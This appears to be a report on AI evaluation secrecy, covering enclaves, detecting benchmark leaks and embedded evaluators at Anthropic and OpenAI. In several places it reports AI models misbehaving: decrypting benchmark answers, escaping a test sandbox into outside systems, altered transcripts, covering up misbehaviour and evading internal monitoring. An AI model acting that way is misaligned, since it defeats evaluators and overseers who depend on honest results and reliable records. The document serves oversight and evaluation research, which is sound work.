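An enclave can prove that a particular file produced the result, but not that customers get the same model. The evaluator can't inspect the weights, so it has to rely on the developer to say which version it tested. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing signed results in a public registry, where users could check that they are using the audited model. For this to work, the developer would also have to prove what its commercial service is running, probably by moving the service into enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than one test. Comparing the tested and commercial models' replies to harmless prompts would be easier, but it might miss a change that affects only replies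 to dangerous questions.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer may not need test-detecting software like Volkswagen's, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system. An enclave makes gaming the test even easier, because the developer prepares a copy of the model for the test and knows that every prompt the copy receives will come from the evaluator. It could add a stricter filter to that copy without seeing any of the questions. The list of approved functions wouldn't prevent this, because it stops code from sending data out but not from changing the answers. An evaluator would have to read the code to find the filter, and AVERI couldn't read all of Google's code.

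An enclave that reports a score for each version also doesn't stop a developer from testing several and choosing the best. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing that the developer will receive no results until it has named the version it will release.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that keeping a test secret would protect against a developer training its model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the evaluator's tasks. Secrecy does make this much harder if the developer knows nothing about the tasks. But the hazards that AILuminate tests for are public, so any developer can write thousands of its own prompts about cyberattacks or self-harm and train on those. That training may only teach the model to handle prompts that look like a benchmark.

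## How can an evaluator tell that its test has leaked?

Most private tests still run on the developer's own servers, so an evaluator has to look afterwards for signs that its questions have entered a model's training data. SecureBio compares scores on shared and holdout tasks, adds canary strings, and checks whether any of its tasks have become public. These checks can catch a leak but can't rule one out.

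### Comparing shared items with a holdout set

A model that has memorised some of the shared items should do better on them than on an equally hard holdout set. Suppose each set has 100 items and the model gets about half right. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. A gap must exceed about 14 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 20.

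A real leak can produce a smaller gap. If the model has memorised a fifth of the shared answers and its true success rate is 50%, the expected gap is 10 points. With 100 items in each set, the evaluator has only a 29% chance of getting a significant result. Raising that chance, called statistical power, to 80% requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 390 items in each set.

| Items in each set | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gap |
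|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 17% |
| 100 | 14 points | 29% |
| 200 | 10 points | 52% |
| 390 | 7 points | 80% |

A leak is harder to detect in a strong model. At a true success rate of 95%, memorising a fifth of the answers adds one percentage point to the score, and an evaluator would need about 6,700 items in each set to detect it reliably. But such a small gain is also less misleading.

Two sets of 390 make 780 items, which is feasible for short questions but not for most agent tasks. Each agent task needs a working environment and a reliable way to mark the result, and a single attempt can take hours. DeepSWE, a programming test that Epoch AI tracks, has 113 tasks. If its makers held out half of them, only a gap above about 18 points would be significant. Agents attempt each DeepSWE task four times, which reduces the effect of luck in a single attempt. Repeated attempts don't help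 if an agent always solves some tasks and always fails others, because the gap still depends on which tasks are in which set.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget. That is sensible for measuring ability, but a test big enough to rank models may be much too small to reveal a leak.

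### What a gap doesn't prove

The two sets may differ in difficulty, as may have happened with FrontierMath Tier 4. The best protection is to write all the items first and then choose at random which ones to hold out. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already allows for. An evaluator that has already shared its items can instead test an older model whose training ended before the test existed. If that model's scores show a similar gap, the cause is probably a difference in difficulty.

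Training on similar tasks can also produce a gap by improving the model's real ability. If the shared set contains more virology than the holdout and the developer has improved its virology training, the model will do better on the shared set without having seen any of it. Even when a leak causes the gap, the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the leak was deliberate.

### What the comparison misses

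Some kinds of gaming raise or lower scores on shared and holdout items together. For example, a filter that detects the evaluator's account or style of question treats both sets of items alike.

Choosing between versions of a model may leave no visible gap either. If a developer picks the best of ten equally good versions by their scores on 100 shared items, the chosen version's score on those items will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Its holdout score will not be inflated, but a 7.7-point gap is well below the 14 points needed for significance. If the developer chooses by a total score that includes the holdout, both scores are inflated and the expected gap disappears.

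The holdout also loses some of its value the first time the evaluator sends it through a developer's API. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the evaluator then has to trust the developer not to change its logging policy, and every researcher who handles the questions not to make a mistake. The evaluator could use a fresh part of the holdout for each test and treat that part as shared afterwards, but at 390 items per comparison, the holdout would soon run out.

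Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't stop every leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which a model can get an answer without using the ability under test, and a private test set closes only the first:

- **Direct:** the test item is in the training data.
- **Derivative:** the item is secret, but the published paper or case report behind it is in the training data.
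- **Temporal:** the item asks for a prediction, and the model's training data already includes the outcome.
- **Distributional:** the item is new, but it follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model doesn't need the intended reasoning.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web or in a leftover file.

The second route is a particular problem for biology tests, because experts often base the questions on published research. Not everyone would call this contamination, since a model that has learned a dangerous fact from a paper has that knowledge. But the overlap matters if the evaluator claims to measure reasoning.

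An evaluator has to read the record of an agent's actions to catch it acquiring answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. But records can be unreliable. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and that an investigation found altered transcripts.

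### Canary strings and leaked files

Canary strings began as a way to prevent leaks. The files of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, contain a unique string, with a request that developers filter out any document containing it. If a model can reproduce the string, the filter has evidently missed something. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, reports that models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can do so. The post adds that Google chooses to remove benchmarks by other methods rather than filter by canary string.

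A model can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string without having been trained on BIG-bench, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation and in the canaries of many other benchmarks. An evaluator learns more from a string that it uses nowhere else. If it gives each recipient a different string, it can also tell whose copy leaked.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary and a two-stage search for it. The first stage looks for an exact copy, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. The second looks for near misses by calculating a similarity score. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn a piece of the model's output into the canary, divides by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. One wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

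This design has two weaknesses. First, 22 of the canary's 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", with hyphens. A model that guessed those and got the last six wrong would still have a similarity of 0.79, so the threshold has to be higher than that. Second, the same canary appears in both the public files and the private set. *AgentFairBench* treats a match as a sign of a private leak if the developer never had access to the public files, but an evaluator can rarely know that. A separate string for the private set would solve this second problem.

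Canary strings work badly for tests run through an API. If the evaluator leaves the string out of its prompts, the developer's logs contain unmarked questions. Including it lets a filter spot the test, and the model might recognise it too. A developer that intends to cheat can also delete the string.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes hiding the marker in the questions' wording. A language model rewrites the questions with a slight statistical preference for certain words, and a model trained on them picks up a trace of that preference. The researchers deliberately contaminated the training data of small models (about a billion parameters) and tested for the trace. The evidence was stronger when the training data contained more copies of the benchmark and the model's score had risen more as a result. A developer can't remove this marker by deleting one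 string, though thorough rewording might weaken it. The evaluator has to add the watermark before anyone sees the test.

Searching the web and public code repositories for leaked files is simpler. A copy of the questions proves that they have leaked, and its date may show which models could have trained on it, but not whether any did. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the test is still secret, because the evaluator can't search the developer's logs. The evaluator should avoid pasting whole questions into a search engine, which would disclose them to another company.

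### Reworded items

An evaluator can check whether the score drops when it changes the wording or numbers in its items, or when it uses new items written in the same style, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. A drop suggests memorisation, unless the changed or new items are harder. An experiment in *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that the lack of a drop is less informative.

Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on a secret pairing between a code in the task and one of the answers, so a model without the secret could only guess. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks so that differences in difficulty could not affect the result. Across two models and two programming languages, training on the secrets raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points.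 The gain was almost the same on reworded tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh changed the tasks' structure as well.

In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues described earlier, rewording leaked maths problems removed the gain. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions tied to particular wording, while Singh's had learned short facts that stayed true when the wording changed. Many questions about dangerous biology also have short factual answers, so rewording may not reveal a leak there. The size of Singh's gains is a poor guide to real leaks because each copy saw every secret 64 times during fine-tuning.

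A cleverer change is to make the leaked answer wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes researchers editing a task so that it contradicted one of its original hidden marking rules. Kimi K3.1 still followed the old rule, a mistake that greater ability wouldn't explain. An evaluator could do the same with a sample of its own items and count how often a model gives the old answer. The evaluator should also run the sample on an older model, in case the old answer is a common error.

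### Statistical tests for memorised text

OpenAI advises evaluators to check whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this by asking models to list their instructions for 66 tasks. An AI judge found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists for 34 of the tasks and in Kimi K3's lists for 6.

Reciting a test item is usually, but not always, strong evidence of exposure. The four base models in the same paper all wrote out 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model that has just read one sentence of a pair can work out the other. The paper acknowledges that a failure to recite doesn't prove the training data was clean. Its method also needs a base model, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

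Other methods look for signs of memorisation in the probabilities a model gives to each word. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models. They gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

**LLM Dataset Inference** tests whether a model predicts the suspect texts better than texts it has never seen. Under controlled conditions, it was correct in 28 of 32 cases. But it wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on parts of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks, probably because the suspect and comparison texts differed in style or difficulty.

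**Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** generates artificial comparison texts, so it doesn't need unseen real texts. A typical benchmark contains too little text to generate good artificial ones. The method got 12 of 32 answers right with benchmark-sized samples and 23 of 32 with far more data.

**CoDeC** puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. This usually helps a model predict text it hasn't seen, but can make its predictions worse if it has memorised the dataset. CoDeC gave similar scores to parts of a dataset a model had trained on and parts it hadn't, so it can't confirm that a particular set of questions leaked.

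A randomly chosen holdout gives an evaluator the comparison texts that LLM Dataset Inference needs. But the method also needs the model's output probabilities, which AL1 access doesn't include. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final test, more than many safety tests contain. They studied models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the methods may behave differently on larger ones.

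Results for programming tests are no better. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) introduces a detector that reached an average precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.65 on code benchmarks. About a third of the items it flagged had not leaked, and it missed about a third of those that had. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that detectors become less reliable when the leaked text is paraphrased. At these error rates, a positive result justifies asking the developer for its records but does not justify accusing it of cheating.

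### Retiring and replacing items

Once an evaluator has good evidence that an item has leaked, it should stop counting that item. If a single question turns up on a website, the evaluator can drop only that question. If the evidence points to the developer's logs, every item the evaluator sent to that developer is suspect.

A replacement benchmark may also have faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company was dropping that widely used programming benchmark because of contamination and flawed tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

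Changing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. According to a social-media post listed on backlist, a link-sharing site, every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points when the makers of Terminal-Bench fixed 31% of its tasks. Comparing an old model's score on the original version with a new model's score on the fixed one could therefore overstate progress.

Evaluators can limit the problem by building each version of a test the same way. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a private test whose makers rebuild it from each new six-month batch of research papers, using the same eight subjects and three question formats. Rebuilding it takes little work because the questions come from the papers' text, but one batch of papers may still be harder than another. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need experts to write each item, so they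 are more difficult to replace.

Another way is to run older models on the new version. METR did this when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. Suppose a model scored 60% on the old test and its successor scores 55% on the new one. If the older model scores 45% on the new test, the successor has improved by 10 points on the same test. The evaluator can do this only while the developer still offers the older model, and every rerun through an API sends the new questions to another set of logs.

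The evaluator could instead reuse some old items in the new test to compare difficulty. These items are the most likely to have leaked because they have been in use the longest. If a model has memorised them, the new items will look harder than they are, and adjusting for difficulty will make the model's score too high.

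## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators into their offices, closer to the training data and logs that could show whether a test has leaked. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Companies and evaluators set up these assessments mainly to examine how a developer uses and supervises its own models, but the arrangement also changes what confidential information each side can see about the other.

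### The first visits

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One of them let some agents' activity escape monitoring, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The fault was in the company's software, so an evaluator who only had API access to the model could not have found it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no procedure for cases where the company declines to fix something.

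In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research work inside the company for six days in July and August to investigate the models' behaviour. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could ask questions and address limitations in drafts of their report. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the datasets they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They concluded that one of the models' main motivations was to understand how the scoring program worked.

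Even while working in OpenAI's offices, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

In October, METR published the results of another exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents, and they also found new weaknesses. The record is short, and nobody knows how many faults the evaluators missed, but they found faults in both companies' monitoring that the companies had not noticed.

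### The September commitments

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

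Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, since a company could keep it through ordinary remote testing.

Anthropic's first new partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

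*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The fee still creates a conflict of interest. Accenture may also have other commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-member team's equipment and workspace. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk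 analysis.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.
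- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December.
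- **Goodfire** will study models' internal calculations during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and the description fits that better than it fits an independent audit.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems** | METR: almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce: a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
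| **Staff** | Six METR employees. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators in general as able to speak directly to its employees | Six Apollo employees, who can talk freely only to pre-approved OpenAI staff. OpenAI must approve Transluce's team |
| **Equipment** | Company equipment and workspace | Transluce: on-site devices and a temporary workspace |
| **Duration** | Amodei promised "ongoing access" | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 |
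| **Payment** | METR refuses payment from developers; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: editorial control, but no results about internal-only models |
| **Redaction** | In METR's October assessment, any non-public information | Apollo: confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |

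The biggest differences are in access and duration. A team with ongoing access can follow up an unexpected finding months later and check whether a fix still works after the company changes its systems. Transluce will have six weeks, and will need some of that time to learn how OpenAI's tests work.

The redaction terms are more alike than the announcements suggest. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties. But METR says that for its October assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

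The ban on Transluce publishing anything about internal-only models is more restrictive in one way, because a company's most capable model may be one it uses internally and hasn't released. If Transluce found serious deception in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of OpenAI's board but not the public. This undercuts a main reason for embedding evaluators, which is to examine the risks from models before anyone outside the company can use them.

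### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's critics think these arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Evaluators need to interview staff, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing." She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

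OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

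The access may be useful, as OpenAI says, but it isn't what Altman described. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord. But he points out that OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning Altman's promise, and he takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a larger assessment in 2027, which will better show whether the pilot is a first step, although they haven't settled the details.

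There is a reasonable argument for withholding Slack messages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that internal messages mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans. OpenAI could still give assessors access to the channels its safety and monitoring teams use, since the critics are mainly concerned with those conversations.

### Access and reasons for refusing it

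Evaluators and researchers had proposed stronger terms before OpenAI signed its agreements. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a similar standard, which could also be based on the access that senior alignment researchers have.

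An evaluator's access has to be compared with that of particular employees, because developers restrict what their own staff can see. A billing engineer may have no access to training data, and a company could give an evaluator the same permissions and truthfully call them "employee-level".

Even a good list of permissions will leave something out, because evaluators can't predict what they will find. GovAI's paper therefore recommends that developers grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant such requests. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's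 board.

If a developer explains why it is refusing a request, the evaluator can propose an alternative. For example, if the developer won't share training data because it contains customers' conversations, the evaluator could ask for the data without those conversations, or ask a member of staff to search it. If the developer gives no reason, the evaluator can only report the refusal.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. OpenAI and Apollo have adopted this approach, and one of the four claims Apollo is testing is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. When a claim is precise, both sides know what evidence the evaluator needs, and it is harder for the developer to present a narrow check as a general approval. But an evaluator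 who looks only at agreed claims may miss a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about, so contracts could set aside time for the evaluator to investigate whatever it likes.

Apollo's principles also warn that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. GovAI's paper recommends that the developer make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings, and that serious disputes go to the board or another oversight body. It also recommends that evaluators be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. American regulators already keep inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

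Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, the paper recommends regular reviews and extra ones after serious incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes plans for METR to independently review two incidents involving Anthropic's models. A company that brings in evaluators only after an incident learns about its weaknesses late, though the evaluators do have a real failure to study.

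### Redaction and retaliation

The Forum's letter would give developers a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. GovAI's paper also proposes narrow redaction rights, and would have the evaluator state whether any redactions are material to its conclusions.

These limits might not have changed METR's October report much, because Anthropic's stated reason for its cuts would probably count as protecting intellectual property. A narrow list of permitted reasons mainly prevents a developer from hiding a finding just because it is embarrassing. Readers still can't see evidence that really is a trade secret. Transluce's agreement partly remedies this, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report and could act on evidence that the public can't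 see.

GovAI's paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluator could still announce the assessment's purpose and dates. This might attract companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. But it would give them a way to hide the most important results, and the paper instead recommends guaranteeing that developers can't block publication.

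Embedded evaluators may have more to lose from an unfavourable report than remote ones, because the developer can take away their desks and internal access as well as their API access. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding whatever they conclude. METR is fairly secure financially, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update. Accenture's position is weaker if its work at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's money.

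Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may befriend them or hope for a job there, which creates another kind of pressure. GovAI's paper suggests rotating evaluators between reviews, having colleagues outside the company check their findings, and making them wait before they can join a developer they have assessed or its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A waiting period would have covered the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment. It would also make recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people, so the paper treats disclosing and managing conflicts as especially important.

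The developer's employees also need protection. They may tell an evaluator in the next room about concerns they haven't raised with management. But Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is sensible because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

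The procedure could still discourage people from speaking. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only a few people know, managers may be able to guess who told Apollo. This is an inference from the terms, and no source here reports that it has happened. GovAI's paper warns that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and it recommends that agreements preserve any legal whistleblowing rights.

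### What the company could learn about the test

These terms mostly protect the developer's secrets. What they mean for the secrecy of the evaluator's tests is largely a matter of inference.

Having evaluators work inside the company is safer for the developer in some ways. A remote evaluator needs login details that someone could steal and use over the internet. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. When evaluators work on site, the developer can keep sensitive material on its own machines. GovAI's paper lists other possible controls, including escorts, activity logs, automatic detection of unusual behaviour, and checks on anything the evaluator takes away.

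The same controls could expose the evaluator's methods more than an API does. If the evaluator puts its answer keys and marking rules on a company laptop, the company's security staff may be able to read them. The logs could also show which transcripts the evaluator opened, what it searched for and which tests it wrote but decided not to run. A developer that studied those records could learn how the evaluator thinks, which would help it prepare for tests the evaluator hasn't written yet.

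The risk depends on the kind of assessment. Transluce is mainly reviewing OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI already knows. But its agreement lets it run some of its own evaluations on the available models, and if those include private test items, Transluce would have to bring them into OpenAI's systems. When METR attacks a company's monitoring system, it has to explain how its attacks work anyway so the company can fix the faults. METR could hold back some related attacks for a retest, as long as it didn't store them on the company's equipment.

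Two of the practical suggestions in GovAI's paper could make gaming easier. One is for developers to label evaluators' traffic, so that attacks on a live monitoring system don't set off false alarms. A filter could also use the labels to pick out requests to treat differently. The other suggestion, which the paper takes from Apollo Research, is for early pilots to begin with tests that the evaluator supplies and the developer runs on its own checkpoints. The developer would not have to open its training systems to outsiders, but the evaluator would have to give the developer the whole test.

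An access agreement could reduce these risks by extending the ban on training and screening to device logs, notes and search histories. It could also let the company record when an evaluator opens a sensitive file, but not what the evaluator types. The company has good reasons to resist these limits, since activity logs are one of its main protections against evaluators stealing secrets.

### What the evaluator could learn about gaming

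Evaluators with access to training data and internal records could detect several kinds of gaming that outside tests detect poorly or miss. None of the assessments described above reports that evaluators used their access to check whether a developer had trained on an evaluator's test, so the uses below are also inferences.

**Searching the training data** is the most direct check for a leak. An exact copy of a secret question there is close to proof of exposure, unlike a positive result from the statistical methods described earlier. To avoid typing its questions into the company's search tool, the evaluator could convert each run of, say, 13 words into a hash, a short fingerprint, and have the company compare these with hashes of its own data. A match would reveal to the company only text it already had. This method would miss reworded questions, so the evaluator would also need to read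 any data that resembled its test.

The search has to cover all the data. GovAI's paper suggests showing evaluators a sample of training environments, because developers worry mainly about sharing them in bulk. A sample can reveal a common problem but will often miss a rare one. Suppose a leaked test file appears ten times in the training data and the evaluator reads a random 1% of the documents. The chance of seeing the file is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 copies, it rises to 63%. If the developer chooses which documents to show, the evaluator can't calculate the chance.

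By testing earlier checkpoints, an evaluator could find out when a suspicious improvement happened. A test of the finished model can show that it has learned to behave well in the evaluator's old scenarios but not in new ones. Testing the checkpoints would narrow the cause down to one stage of training, and the evaluator could then read the data from that stage.

Checkpoints can also reveal behaviour that has disappeared by release. GovAI's paper warns that signs of scheming may increase during training and then vanish if the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. It suggests looking for worrying behaviour that rises and then falls sharply. Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, for example, found that o3 became more suspicious of tests during training, a change nobody could have traced from the released model alone.

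An evaluator inside the company could use **records of other candidate versions** to check whether the developer had tested several and submitted the one with the best score. Testing on a holdout set often doesn't reveal this. The evaluator could count the versions, read the scores for each one and ask staff why they chose the one they submitted.

**The code that handles incoming requests** could show whether the company sends an evaluator's prompts to a different model or a stricter filter. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that evaluators can do this kind of inspection, because one fault it found was in the software that decides which agents' activity to monitor. The evaluator would have to confirm that the code it read was the code the company was running.

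All these checks depend on complete and accurate records. A developer could leave a dataset out of the search or delete scores it wanted to hide. Models may also tamper with the evidence. METR warned in October that AI systems had started covering up their misbehaviour, and recommended that companies treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical security systems. Interviews can help because an employee may mention a dataset or a discarded version that doesn't appear in the documents.

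An evaluator could get many of these benefits without exposing its private test questions by using two teams. One would work inside the company, inspecting training data and internal records, and would never see the questions. The other would keep the questions outside the company and run them through an API or, better, in a secure enclave. METR already does both embedded and remote work with Anthropic, so it might be able to divide its staff this way. The inside team would need permission to tell the outside team what kinds of training data the company had used. Otherwise, the outside team might write new questions that closely resembled that data.

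## How much of its method should an evaluator publish?

An evaluator that keeps its test secret still has to decide how much of it to describe in its report. Readers need the method to judge what a score means, and other researchers need it to repeat the work. But the developer can use the same details to prepare its next model for the test.

### The case for openness

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, it wants them to report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. A score alone can mislead, because readers can't tell how precise it is without knowing how many questions there were. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence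 interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

Secrecy can also hide a bad test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that in a private test, only the curator controls the questions, the scoring and who gets tested. It gives the example of a test built only from questions that model A solves and model B fails, which makes A look superior even if it isn't.

The same worry applies to governments. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House framework for testing frontier models under which the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the "trusted partners" with early access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access to outside evaluators. As its title implies, granting access is not itself evidence about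 a company's models. Readers also need to know what the evaluators examined and how they reached their conclusions.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to publish a set of evaluations alongside its classified ones. Taylor helped establish the centre and now runs a company that develops verifiable AI. One objection is that publishing evaluations shows adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them partly for that reason.

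The comparison with ciphers supports publishing an evaluator's method more than it supports publishing the questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm because each user has a secret key, and keeping the questions private protects a test in a similar way. But a developer that knows the test method can retrain its model to suit the test, whereas an attacker can't redesign a cipher.

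According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of government testing bodies agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but they left open what evaluators should share. The Canadian paper was one member's answer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency, except for details that could help attackers or contaminate training data. The network discussed the wider subject in Seoul in July.

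### The case for secrecy

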